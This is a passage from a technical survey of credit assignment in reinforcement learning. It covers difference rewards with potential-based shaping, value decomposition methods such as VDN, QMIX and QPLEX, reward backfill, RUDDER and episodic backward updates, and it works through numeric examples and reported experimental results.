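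That term also brings back noise. Suppose the contributions of 100 agents vary independently from step to step, so that a difference reward has variance σ² and the team reward has variance 100σ². With γ = 0.9, the extra term adds 0.81 × 99σ², so the shaped reward has a variance of about 81σ². Less of the noise cancels in the test problems of Devlin and colleagues, because they calculate the reward from the positions that agents move into, so the subtracted potential belongs to the previous step.

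The other combination, Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP), starts from the difference reward and adds a potential that a person has written for the task:

D_i + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

DRiP has a weaker guarantee because it preserves the equilibria of a team that learns from difference rewards, which may differ from those of the team reward. In the two-door example, any potential changes both totals by the same constant, so door B stays 5 points ahead. Difference rewards alter the equilibria in this example, and Devlin and colleagues noted that they must do so in some problem, given a proof that only potential-based shaping is always safe.

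CaP's potential depends on what the teammates are doing, so the same position can have different potentials at different times. The guarantee still holds if the program calculates the potential once, when the agent enters a state, and uses the same number when the agent leaves it. For DQN, this means storing both potentials with each transition instead of recalculating them from a changing reward model when drawing a batch.

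### How the shaped rewards performed

Devlin and colleagues tested both combinations over 30 runs per setting, using tabular Q-learning with exact counterfactuals and no replay memory. In their beach problem, each of 100 agents either stayed in its section of a five-section beach or moved to a neighbouring one. A section with x visitors scored x·e^(−x/7), so the best arrangement put seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total score of about 10.3.

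In the single-step version, DRiP converged 23.8 times as fast as difference rewards alone. But its hand-written potential nearly specified the solution, since it rewarded each agent for going to its section in the best arrangement. CaP, which used no such knowledge, beat the team reward alone but lost to the team reward combined with the same potential. When episodes lasted five steps, the potential helped the team reward much less, and CaP beat the team reward both with and without it. DRiP performed best in both cases.

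A bad potential, which drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections, lowered the final performance of both the team reward and DRiP. This is compatible with the guarantee, which allows shaping to steer agents into a worse equilibrium. DRiP's performance fell less, and with the bad potential it still matched the team reward with its best potential.

In the other problem, four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points near the corners, one worth five times as much as each of the others. The potential was an agent's distance from the centre, which encouraged exploration without revealing where the points were. On a 10 × 10 grid, CaP beat the team reward, DRiP beat everything else, and agents that learned only from their own observations matched those with difference rewards.

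On a 100 × 100 grid where 5% of actions failed, those selfish agents did significantly better than agents with difference rewards, the reverse of the order in FLARE. Agents earned nothing from a point more than ten cells away, so most early moves had no effect on any reward. Removing the teammates' noise therefore could not help an agent find its first point. Adding the distance potential raised the performance of difference rewards by 196%, which gave the best result of any method.

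DRiP with the counterfactual as its potential usually did worse than difference rewards alone. Devlin and colleagues attribute this to the noise added by expressing the same information twice. They recommend CaP when the guarantee matters and DRiP otherwise. The two-door example suggests, more specifically, that DRiP is risky whenever an agent's action can change what its teammates can earn later.

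## Does adding up agents' values already assign counterfactual credit?

Difference rewards change the reward before Q-learning receives it. Value decomposition keeps the team reward but changes the network, building the team's Q-value from one Q-value per agent. Under certain conditions, the agents' values end up containing a counterfactual baseline, even though the training program never calculates what the team would have earned without drone 1.

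### One error for the whole team

VDN, the value-decomposition network of Sunehag and colleagues, adds the agents' values:

Q_tot(s, a) = Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i),

where h_i is what agent i has observed and done so far. The TD target is the usual one for the team, y = r + γ max Q_tot(s′, a′). Finding that maximum takes no search through joint actions, because a sum is largest when each of its terms is largest. Ten drones with five actions each need only 50 values. For the same reason, each drone can pick its best action alone after training, and together they will have picked the joint action with the highest Q_tot.

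Suppose the three drones' values for the actions they took are 12, 10 and 8, so Q_tot is 30. The team earns 16, the best next values add up to 20, and γ = 0.9. The target is 16 + 18 = 34 and the TD error is 4. The gradient for drone i's weights is

∂loss/∂θ_i = −2 (y − Q_tot) ∂Q_i/∂θ_i,

so the same error of 4 reaches every drone's network, and all three values rise, even if drone 3's photograph was redundant. A single transition therefore assigns no individual credit. Credit emerges over many transitions, because one set of values has to fit all of them. If the targets are just as high when drone 3 stays put, the best fit gives its two actions the same value.

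Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small neural network called the mixing network. Its weights cannot be negative, so Q_tot never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

This is enough to keep the agents' separate choices consistent with the best joint action. Other networks generate the mixing weights from the full state, so a drone's value can matter a lot in one state and very little in another. Each agent now receives the team's error multiplied by the slope ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i. With slopes of 1.5, 1 and 0.2, a team error of 4 gives the three agents errors of 6, 4 and 0.8. The mixing network is needed only during training.

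The consistency requirement, called the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) principle, is that the agents' own best actions must together form the best joint action. VDN and QMIX satisfy it but cannot represent every value function that does. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) can represent all of them. Its network measures how far the value of each agent's action falls below that of the agent's best action, and multiplies each shortfall by a positive weight that can depend on the whole joint action.

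### The baseline hidden in the sum

With the same two lead authors, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what VDN's values converge to when the program fits them as well as possible to a fixed set of targets. They assume that each agent's observation reveals the state. They also assume decentralised data, which means that the agents who collected the data chose their actions independently of one another and tried every action with some probability. When all n agents see the state directly, the result is

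Q_i(s, a_i) = E[y(s, (a_-i, a_i))] − ((n − 1)/n) E[y(s, a)] + w_i(s).

The first term is the average target when agent i takes action a_i and its teammates act as they did in the data. The second is the average target when all agents act as they did in the data. The last term is an arbitrary number for each agent, and these numbers sum to zero across the team.

The formula is easier to follow if we start with the sum. When the agents chose independently, the best additive fit is the overall average target plus a correction for each agent:

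Q_tot(s, a) = ȳ + Σ_i [ȳ_i(a_i) − ȳ],

where ȳ is the overall average and ȳ_i(a_i) is the average for agent i's action. Giving each agent its own correction and an equal share of ȳ produces the theorem's formula. The correction is a difference reward, averaged over the teammates' actions, in which the default is to redraw agent i's action from the policy that collected the data. It is the aristocrat utility with TD targets in place of rewards and the past policy in place of the current one.

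The targets include future rewards, so VDN, like COMA, subtracts after adding up rewards over time and avoids the two-door problem. It can also remove much of the noise that teammates cause. If the agents' contributions are additive, the other drones' values account for what those drones earned, so drone 1's value doesn't have to.

Because the numbers w_i are arbitrary, only the differences between the values of one agent's own actions are meaningful. Adding 5 to all of drone 1's values and subtracting 5 from all of drone 2's leaves Q_tot unchanged, so a high Q_1 does not mean that drone 1 contributed more than drone 2. Rashid and colleagues make the related point that each Q_i is strictly a utility and does not estimate a return.

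Like VDN, COMA subtracts an average over the agent's own actions, but it subtracts the whole average, while VDN subtracts (n − 1)/n of it. Suppose the team earns 1 whatever anyone does, and the episode ends. VDN gives each agent 1 − (n − 1)/n = 1/n, while COMA gives each agent 1 − 1 = 0. Losing this constant does no harm in a policy gradient, where only the comparison between actions matters. The constant matters in Q-learning because the sum of the agents' values becomes part of the target for the previous step. If every agent's value were 0, that target would leave out the reward of 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that value factorisation makes the credits add up to the team return by construction, but in VDN they add up to the fitted Q_tot, which can be far from the true return.

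### Accurate averages, wrong choice

Suppose two agents each decide once whether to act. The team earns 8 if both act, −12 if only agent 1 acts, and 0 otherwise. In the data, each agent acted half the time, independently of the other, so the overall average reward is −1 and the baseline is ½ × (−1) = −0.5.

When agent 1 acts, the team averages (8 − 12)/2 = −2, and when it abstains, the team averages 0. Adding 0.5 to each average gives agent 1 values of −1.5 for acting and 0.5 for abstaining. The team averages 4 when agent 2 acts and −6 when it abstains, so agent 2's values are 4.5 and −5.5.

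| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | True payoff | VDN's fitted Q_tot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Acts | 8 | 3 |
| Acts | Abstains | −12 | −7 |
| Abstains | Acts | 0 | 5 |
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | −5 |

Agent 1 abstains and agent 2 acts, so the team gets 0 instead of 8. The credit is accurate in that acting was a bad choice for agent 1 when its teammate abstained half the time. But agent 2 has since learned to act, and the value of agent 1's action does not reflect this. COMA with a perfect critic would have the same difficulty if both policies were still at 50%. Agent 1's advantage for acting would be 4 when agent 2 acts and −6 when it abstains, which averages to −1, the same as VDN's correction.

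The fitted values are wrong by 5 in every row, and more data would not change them, because no sum of two numbers can fit these four payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* has a similar two-by-two game in which VDN is wrong by 8 everywhere. QMIX doesn't solve the example above either. Acting is better for agent 1 if agent 2 acts and worse if agent 2 abstains, and QMIX can't represent this because its mixing network never reverses an agent's ranking of its actions. Its best fit to the same data is 4 for both outcomes in which agent 2 acts, and agent 1 still abstains.

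A poor fit in one state also affects decisions in earlier states. Rashid and colleagues built a game in which agent 1 first chooses between two second-round games. In one, the agents always earn 7. In the other, they earn 8 if both pick action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. After training on random play, VDN valued the outcome worth 8 at only 6.51, so agent 1 chose the game that always gives 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and chose the better game. It succeeded here because B is the better action for each agent whatever the other does.

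### Estimates that grow without limit

The error can also compound. Wang and colleagues prove this with a two-state game for two agents, each with two actions. In the main state, the team earns 1 if both agents choose the first action and 0 otherwise. The game stays there unless both choose the second action, which moves it permanently to a state where the team earns nothing.

With γ = 0.9, the main state is worth 10, since the team can earn 1 at every step. Suppose VDN starts with this correct value and uses data from uniformly random actions. The four targets are 1 + 9 = 10 when both choose the first action, 9 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. The best additive fit gives 12 for the first of these, because a sum cannot represent a loss that happens only when both agents choose the second action. Q-learning takes the maximum, so 12 becomes the new value of the main state. The next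 round gives 14.25 and the one after that about 16.8. In general, each round turns a value V into

0.75 + 1.25γV,

which grows forever if γ is above 0.8. Practitioners usually set γ to between 0.9 and 0.99. Wang and colleagues prove that the values diverge from any starting point.

VDN with neural networks diverged on this game too. So did QMIX, but Wang and colleagues traced its divergence to the activation function in its mixing network, which is linear for positive inputs, and found that a bounded function stopped it. Methods that can represent every function satisfying IGM have a much stronger guarantee. Because they can fit every target exactly, they converge to the optimal values given enough exploratory data, even if the agents' choices in the data were correlated. The proof again assumes that observations reveal the state.

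### Learning from recent behaviour

Both failures came from data in which the agents acted at random. Suppose instead that the agents collect new data after each round of fitting, taking their best action except for a 10% chance of a random one. In the game with payoffs of 8 and −12, agent 2 then acts 95% of the time. Acting brings agent 1 an average of 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 12 = 7, compared with 0 for abstaining, so agent 1 switches and the team earns 8. In the two-state game with the same exploration rate, the estimate settles at about 10.2, close to the correct 10, once the agents prefer the first action. The best joint action is common in data from the current policy, so the fit is most accurate for the joint action that the maximum selects.

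Wang and colleagues prove a general version. If the best policy is unique and the agents explore little enough, VDN has at least one stable set of values that produces that policy, and learning that gets close enough to the optimal values keeps choosing it. For three drones with five actions each and γ = 0.9, the proof requires an exploration rate below one in 400,000. Higher rates can also work, since learning in the two-state game was stable at 10% and 1%.

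The guarantee is also local, so it does not ensure that learning will reach the good region. In another game from the paper, two agents each have three actions. The team earns 8 if both choose the first, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. Random data steers both agents away from the first action. From then on, an agent that tries it almost always does so alone, so more data from the current policy makes that action look worse. On random data, VDN valued the best outcome at about −6.2 and QMIX at about −8, while QPLEX was within 0.2 of every payoff. Extra parameters did not help VDN or QMIX. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) continue work on this problem by analysing a loss that weights each joint action's error by how often the policy takes it.

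A replay memory mixes recent transitions with old ones, so it falls between the two kinds of data. It can break the theorem's independence assumption. If drones 1 and 2 both flew north early in training and both fly south now, their actions in the memory are correlated, even though each drone chose independently. The formula for Q_i then no longer holds exactly. Wang and colleagues argue that a simple replacement is unlikely, because a formula for correlated data would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems with no known closed-form solution.

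### StarCraft from stored battles

To see whether these problems matter outside small games, Wang and colleagues trained on recorded battles from nine maps of the StarCraft II combat benchmark. They first trained VDN in the normal way and kept all of its experience, between 20,000 and 50,000 episodes per map. The resulting policies won between 62% and nearly 100% of their battles. They then trained new networks on the recordings alone, giving each unit the full state to match the theory's assumption about observations. They did six runs per map, two on each of three separately collected datasets.

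VDN did poorly, although the recordings came from its own training. QPLEX did well, and so did QTRAN, an older method that uses extra penalty terms to approximate IGM. A version of VDN with about as many parameters as QPLEX did better on some easy maps, but did not fundamentally improve on the harder ones. These results support the claim that VDN's limited form makes it depend on fresh data. They are weaker evidence for the credit formula, because the experiment did not measure it and the recordings mix many policies, so they do not strictly meet the independence assumption.

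### Individual rewards for choosing what to replay

In value decomposition, a replayed team transition normally trains every agent's network at once. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFER*, wanted to replay individual agents' experiences instead, so that a network could spend more of its training on the ones it predicts badly. That requires an individual reward, and they derived one from the mixing network. They looked for rewards r_i that would leave the agents' gradients unchanged if each agent trained on its own TD error. The solution is

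r_i = (y − Q_tot) ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i − γQ_i′ + Q_i,

where Q_i′ is the agent's value in the next state. Rearranged, this means that agent i's own TD error, r_i + γQ_i′ − Q_i, equals the team's error times the agent's slope in the mixing network.

With a team error of 4 and a slope of 1.5, drone 1's error is 6. If its value is 12 now and 10 in the next state, its individual reward is 6 − 9 + 12 = 9. This reward comes from the network's current estimates and changes whenever they do, so it is not a counterfactual. The drones' individual rewards also need not add up to the team reward. In the VDN example at the start, where every slope is 1, next values of 10, 6 and 4 would give individual rewards of 7, 8.6 and 8.4. These total 24, although the team earned 16.

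Hu and colleagues use the individual errors to choose which transitions to replay. The mixing network still trains on whole team transitions. The program then splits a batch into individual transitions and samples those with larger errors more often. With errors of 6 and 0.8, drone 1's transition is about five times as likely to be drawn as drone 3's. The program trains on 80% of the individual transitions at first, and this share rises to 100% over the first 60% of training. VDN would benefit less because its slopes are all 1, so every agent has the same error at a given step and the errors can rank steps but not agents.

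To check the derivation, Hu and colleagues trained QMIX on the individual rewards without selecting among them, and it performed almost identically to ordinary QMIX. Any gain from DIFFER therefore comes from the selection. They added DIFFER to QMIX, QPLEX and a version of QMIX for continuous actions, and tested these on StarCraft, simulated football and simulated robots, with five runs each. The gains were larger when agents had different bodies or jobs, with almost no gain in a battle of 27 identical marines against 30.

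Hu and colleagues illustrate a StarCraft battle in which a team has nine fighters and one healing unit, the medivac. The medivac trained with QMIX flew too close to the enemy and died early, and the team lost. With DIFFER, it stayed at a safe distance and kept healing, and the team won. The medivac's experiences make up only a tenth of an ordinary batch, which may be why DIFFER's selection of experiences helped. DIFFER needs extra computation at every update to calculate the individual rewards and their errors.

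## How does deep Q-learning pass a reward back to earlier actions?

Difference rewards and value decomposition assign credit for a point among drones, but they rely on the TD target to assign it to earlier actions. A one-step target moves value back by only one step per update. So in the earlier example, where a drone recharged, flew twice and then photographed a distant site, its estimate for recharging did not rise until the fourth episode.

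A replay memory does not solve this. If only one of a million stored transitions contains a reward, a program that draws batches of 32 will draw that transition about once every 31,250 batches. Until then, it trains the flights that led to the photograph towards a value of zero. Lee, Choi and Chung (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*, give the example of a row of four positions where only reaching the last one earns a reward. The memory holds one episode of five moves, including one step back. Updating the five moves in reverse order is enough to learn the best route, but a program that draws moves at random needs more than 40 updates to be almost sure of learning it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially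 with the delay.

Errors also build up, because each target contains the network's own estimate for the next state. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) measures this with a combination-lock task of up to 4,096 states, in which the right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A one-step DQN and a DQN whose targets spanned 64 steps had similar TD errors, but the one-step network's Q-values were much further from the true ones, and their error grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

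### Targets that span several steps

An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

y_t = r_t + γ r_t+1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_t+n−1 + γ^n max Q(s_t+n, a′).

With n = 4 and γ = 0.9, the target for recharging is 0.9³, or about 0.73, as soon as the drone has completed the trip once. The rewards and the correct Q-value do not change.

The weakness of a four-step target is that it takes the drone's next three actions from the memory, even if the drone would no longer choose them. Suppose the drone recharged, made a random exploratory turn and photographed nothing. The four-step target for recharging is then 0. Once the network has learned the route, the best next value is 0.81, so a one-step target would correctly be 0.73. In a team, an n-step target also depends on n steps of the teammates' old behaviour.

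According to *Gated Q-learning* (2026), agents in the DQN family commonly use n-step targets despite their bias because the targets improve sample efficiency. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) instead uses long stored sequences to bound Q-values. On average, the best policy earns at least as much as following any stored sequence of actions and then playing optimally, so the algorithm penalises Q-values that violate such inequalities. A lucky sequence can earn more than the true value, which biases the method in random environments, but the method matched or beat one-step learning at every noise level tested.

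### Reward backfill

Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei (2020), in *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning*, change the rewards instead of the length of the target. They took the idea from clicker training, in which a trainer uses a sound to bridge the delay between an animal's action and its treat. When the program draws a batch, it replaces each zero reward with a fraction of the next non-zero reward in the same episode:

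new reward = λ^k × next non-zero reward,

where k is the number of steps until that reward and λ is between 0 and 1. If the program keeps count of the unrewarded steps, each replacement takes the same small amount of work however long the gap is.

With λ = 0.65, the drone that recharges, flies twice and photographs a site worth 1 point gets these rewards:

| Step | Original reward | Backfilled reward |
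|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0 | 0.27 |
| First flight | 0 | 0.42 |
| Second flight | 0 | 0.65 |
| Photograph | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2.35 |

Every action on the route now has a positive target from the first update. But the total reward has risen from 1 to 2.35, and the increase depends on the length of the gap. Suppose the drone can instead photograph a 2-point site immediately, and either photograph ends the episode. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Bonyadi and colleagues used, the near site is worth 2 and the distant one 0.97. After backfilling, the near site is still worth 2, because no empty steps precede it, but the distant one is worth 2.30. Q-learning would choose the distant site, even though its original reward is lower.

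Bonyadi and colleagues prove that backfilling keeps the order of policies if the fractions given out for each reward add up to the same number for every gap and every policy. With λ = 0.65, the sum approaches 1/(1 − 0.65), or about 2.86, as the gap grows, and it is within 0.0001 of that for gaps of 25 steps or more. The condition therefore nearly holds when every gap is long. It holds exactly if the program stops backfilling after a fixed number of steps no greater than the shortest gap.

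The proof contains a mistake about discounting. It multiplies each backfilled reward by the discount for the step where the original reward arrived, but the agent receives the backfilled reward k steps earlier, when rewards are discounted less. The condition should therefore be that the sum of λ^k γ^(−k) is constant. For λ = 0.65 and γ = 0.99, this sum approaches 2.91 instead of 2.86, and it settles almost as quickly. The mistake matters little at these settings but more when λ is close to γ.

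The guarantee also compares whole policies, while Q-learning combines pieces of different episodes. Suppose the drone recharges in the same state in two episodes. In one it goes on to a 10-point site four steps after starting, and in the other it wanders to a 1-point site in the same number of steps. Recharging gets a backfilled reward of 2.7 in the first episode and 0.27 in the second. The memory can hold both rewards, and Q-learning averages them even if the drone stopped wandering long ago. A backfilled reward depends on what the agent does later, so it goes out of date when the agent's behaviour changes, as the aristocrat utility does.

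### The penalty for ending an episode

The paper's other method, self-punishment, subtracts a constant p from the reward whenever an episode ends. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, missing the ball gives a reward of 0, the same as most other moves. With p = 1, a miss gives −1, which distinguishes it from those moves. When Bonyadi and colleagues combine the two methods, backfilling also spreads this penalty to the preceding steps.

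The proof that self-punishment keeps policies in the same order subtracts the same penalty p from every policy's total reward. But the totals are discounted, so a penalty after n steps lowers the total by γ^n × p. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1, that is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 200. If one policy earns a discounted total of 1 and ends after 10 steps, and another earns 0.5 and ends after 200, the penalty changes their totals to 0.10 and 0.37 and reverses their order. The proof is valid only if γ = 1 or all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, self-punishment rewards survival, which often helps in Atari games but is a different goal from scoring points.

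### Thirty Atari games

Bonyadi and colleagues tested the two methods together on 30 Atari games, training for 4,000 episodes per game. They added the methods to DQN and two stronger versions of it. Double DQN uses one network to choose the next action and another to value it, which reduces overestimation. Dueling double DQN also estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action.

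| Algorithm | Games improved, out of 30 | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 26 | 2,800% |
| Double DQN | 19 | 1,900% |
| Dueling double DQN | 19 | 700% |

Performance fell by up to 50% in some of the remaining games. Noisy networks, which learn how much random noise to add to their weights, improved double DQN in 27 games.

These results do not show how much of the gain came from backfilling. Bonyadi and colleagues tested the methods separately only when tuning double DQN on eight of the games, where some values of λ helped and λ = 0.65 was best. Those eight games are among the 30, which favours the chosen settings. Because training lasted a fixed number of episodes, an agent that survived longer got more experience.

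Results in the games with frequent rewards roughly matched the theory. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the gaps between rewards are short, λ = 0.85 and 0.95 gave the worst results. The average gap was at least 25 steps in 23 of the 30 games, but the theorem's condition applies to every gap, and a game with a long average gap can still have many short ones.

### Keeping the episode's total

Dividing the backfilled rewards in the drone example by 2.35 would give 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.43, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. Two decision problems are called return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Such problems have the same best policies, however the rewards are spread over the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues, who introduced the term, prove this for γ = 1. With a smaller γ, a reward counts for more when it arrives earlier,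 so the program must multiply any part it moves back k steps by γ^k.

Their method, RUDDER, trains a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, to predict after every step what an episode's total reward will be. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predictions after the drone's four steps are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the episode earns 1. The new rewards are then 0.7, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and RUDDER adds the missing 0.1 at the end so that the total is still 1. If the drone recharges and then flies the wrong way, the prediction might drop from 0.7 to 0.1, giving that flight a new reward of −0.6.

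The redistribution is optimal when the expected reward for each step is

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_t−1, a_t−1),

where q is the Q-value under the original, delayed rewards. After each step, the expected sum of all later rewards is then zero, so the learner can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards. Potential-based shaping can add a similar difference, but it leaves the delayed reward in place. The price is that a reward now depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so the equation behind Q-learning no longer holds in general. Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept Q-learning on such rewards if each update takes the immediate and the future reward from the same experience.

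The final state may show that the drone photographed the site, so the LSTM could predict the total reward from that state alone and give recharging no credit. RUDDER therefore gives the LSTM the differences between consecutive states, so it has to store information about early events.

### What RUDDER achieved

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks with increasingly long reward delays. In one, an agent could run from a bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or first defuse it for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned significantly faster than every other method at every delay, based on 100 trials each. As the delay increased, its lead grew exponentially over Q-learning with eligibility traces, which spread each TD error over earlier steps.

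Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games, so this experiment does not show what redistribution does for DQN. Averaged over three seeds, RUDDER scored higher than PPO at the end of training in 29 games and lower in 23. It learned faster in 32 games. The gains were largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. The researchers warn that the LSTM takes extra time to train, handles very long sequences poorly and can create misleading rewards, so RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly.

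*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compares RUDDER with a method that looks for the important steps directly, on a task where the agent decides whether to repair a watch and the payoff arrives 50 steps later. The method counts how often each part of the state changes under each action, uses a statistical test to find the parts that the action controls, and records the average return for decisions that affect them. Over 20 seeds, Selvakumar's method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make the right decision 95% of the time, while RUDDER needed 3,327. But the test relies on a fully observed state with a few separate parts, which a drone's camera image does not provide.

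### Fitting a reward to every step

RUDDER's LSTM has to predict the future, and its predictions change as the policy changes. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, fit a simpler model to stored episodes. It gives each state and action a reward r̂(s, a) and learns to make these rewards add up to the episode's total. For an episode of 1,000 steps, that would take 1,000 network evaluations to learn from one number. They therefore draw K of the episode's T steps at random and scale up their sum:

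loss = [total − (T/K) Σ r̂(s_t, a_t)]²,

where the sum runs over the K steps drawn.

The sampling makes the method favour evenly spread rewards, more strongly when K is small. Suppose the model gives the drone's four steps rewards of 0.7, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which correctly add up to 1. If the program draws the first and third steps, it estimates the total as 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and if it draws the second and fourth, as 0.4. Averaged over all pairs, the loss is 0.39, whereas four equal rewards of 0.25 would have a loss of zero. With K = 1, the model learns to give each step an equal share of the total, averaged over the episodes that contain it. With K = T, the preference for even rewards disappears. At the default K = 64 for 1,000 steps, the penalty on uneven rewards is weighted about 1.5% as heavily as at K = 1.

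Ren and colleagues added the method to soft actor-critic, which learns Q-values from a replay memory but uses a separate policy network to choose continuous actions. The memory stores whole episodes with their total rewards, and the program computes each step's reward with the current model. They tested it on simulated robots that received their total reward only at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Over 30 runs per task, it generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER and a method that shares rewards uniformly. It also beat a version without the penalty in most tasks, so some smoothing helped, even though smoothing makes it harder to credit a few decisive steps.

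The tests suit the method because each robot's total was a sum of rewards for single steps, as the model assumes. A reward for photographing two sites in the right order would not fit this assumption. The learned rewards also add up to the total only approximately, whereas RUDDER corrects any remainder. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also learns a reward for each step, but it models how the rewards of neighbouring steps are related.

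### Updating an episode backwards

Lee and colleagues leave the rewards alone and change the order in which values move. Their method, episodic backward update, draws a whole episode from the replay memory and calculates its targets from the last step to the first. Before calculating each target, it replaces the network's estimate for the action the agent took next with a mixture:

β × (target just calculated) + (1 − β) × (network's estimate).

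It then takes the maximum over all the next actions as usual, and trains the network on all the targets at once. If the network's estimates all start at zero and γ = 0.9, the drone's first successful episode gives these targets:

| Step | One-step DQN | Backward update, β = 0.5 | Backward update, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| First flight | 0 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Second flight | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
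| Photograph | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method takes a maximum at every step, so one bad exploratory action does not ruin the targets of earlier steps if the network already assigns a higher value to a better action. An n-step target takes a maximum only at its end. However, the repeated maximum can also carry an overestimate from anywhere in the episode back to the first step. In Atari games, where consecutive frames look almost the same, β = 1 produced Q-values far above the actual returns. Lee and colleagues prove that the method converges to the correct values in deterministic problems, and in stochastic ones if β is small enough.

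They first tested it with β = 1 in 50 random mazes for each density of walls. After 100,000 steps, they measured the length of the agent's route as a multiple of the shortest route. With walls in half the positions, the median was 2.3 for backward updates, 3.1 for n-step DQN and 16.6 for one-step DQN. With walls in a fifth of the positions, n-step DQN was slightly better than backward updates, at 2.2 against 2.4.

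On 49 Atari games, Lee and colleagues scored each agent so that random play was 0% and human play 100%.

| Method | Frames of training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 million | 134% | 40% |
| Backward update, β = 0.5 | 10 million | 254% | 52% |
| Backward update, adaptive β | 20 million | 348% | 93% |
| DQN | 200 million | 241% | 94% |

Judged by the mean score, backward updates seem to need a twentieth of DQN's experience, but a few very high scores can dominate a mean. By the median, the version with a fixed β was still far behind fully trained DQN. The adaptive version nearly matched it with a tenth of the frames, but it trained 11 networks in parallel and repeatedly copied the best one. The fixed-β version needed little extra computation, taking 152 hours for all 49 games compared with 138 for DQN.

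Researchers are still working on the order of updates. *ReversedQ* (2026) extends table-based Q-learning with a backward pass over each finished episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) updates the values of past actions at every step, so it doesn't need a large replay memory, which suits small robots.

### Redistributed rewards inside recent DQN systems

Recent systems have also put redistributed rewards into the replay memory, with less attention to the episode's total reward. *ReLATE* (2025) trains an agent that builds an encoding for sparse data one choice at a time and gets a reward only when the encoding is complete. It holds each episode in a temporary memory, gives every action a share of the credit, and then moves the altered transitions into the main replay memory.

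*ReviBranch* (Dou, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses DQN to speed up branch and bound, which solves optimisation problems by repeatedly splitting them into smaller ones. The agent chooses which variable to split on, and each choice originally earns −1, or 0 if it lets the solver discard part of the search. At the end of an episode, the program weights the total by each step's position and rescales the results to run from −0.1 for the first choice to −0.9 for the last. In a five-step episode, the rewards become −0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9, whether or not any choice let the solver discard something. These rewards still favour short episodes, because they add up to minus half the number of steps, but they no longer distinguish good choices from bad ones within an episode.

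On medium and hard problems, the full system needed 4.0% fewer subproblems than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. When Dou and colleagues removed reward redistribution, performance fell moderately, and they call this component "non-decisive". The version without the record of earlier search states performed much worse, needing 67% more subproblems than the version without redistribution.

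*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) returns to keeping the total reward unchanged. It criticises discounting for giving more credit to recent actions whether or not they mattered, and instead moves each reward back along a graph of the events that explain it. If one of those events is itself explained by an earlier one, part of the reward moves further back. The method still allows the learner to discount the moved rewards, which can change the best policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that has moved back three steps counts as 1 at the earlier step instead of 0.73, so the learner may prefer a different policy from the one that was best under the original rewards.

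## How are rewards shared out across both teammates and time?

When players take turns, the reward for a good move often arrives on a teammate's turn. Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2022), in *Credit-cognisant reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperation*, illustrate this with a small two-player card game. Each player holds three cards ranked 1 to 3 and sees only the other player's cards. A target card lies face up between them. On each turn, a player either plays a card or gives a hint about one of the other player's cards. The first card played ends the game, and the team scores 1 if it matches the target. The best strategy is for the first player to hint at the matching card and the second player to play it.

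In the ordinary Q-learning that Bredell and colleagues use for comparison, each player stores in memory only the reward from its own move, so the hint is stored with a reward of 0. The stored next state is the first player's view right after the hint, before the second player has moved. The TD target takes the maximum over moves that the first player cannot make, because it is not that player's turn.

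Their remedy is the credit-cognisant reward, which is the player's own reward plus the rewards its teammates receive before its next turn:

C_t = r_t + r_t+1 + … + r_t+P−1,

where P is the number of players and r_t is the reward for the move on turn t. The next state also changes. It becomes the player's view when its next turn comes, so the stored transition is (s_t, a_t, C_t, s_t+P). The teammates' moves count as part of the environment's response to the player's own move.

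### The buffer and the last round

Suppose players X and Y have to build a stack of cards in order. Each correct card earns 1 point, and the game ends when the stack reaches 2.

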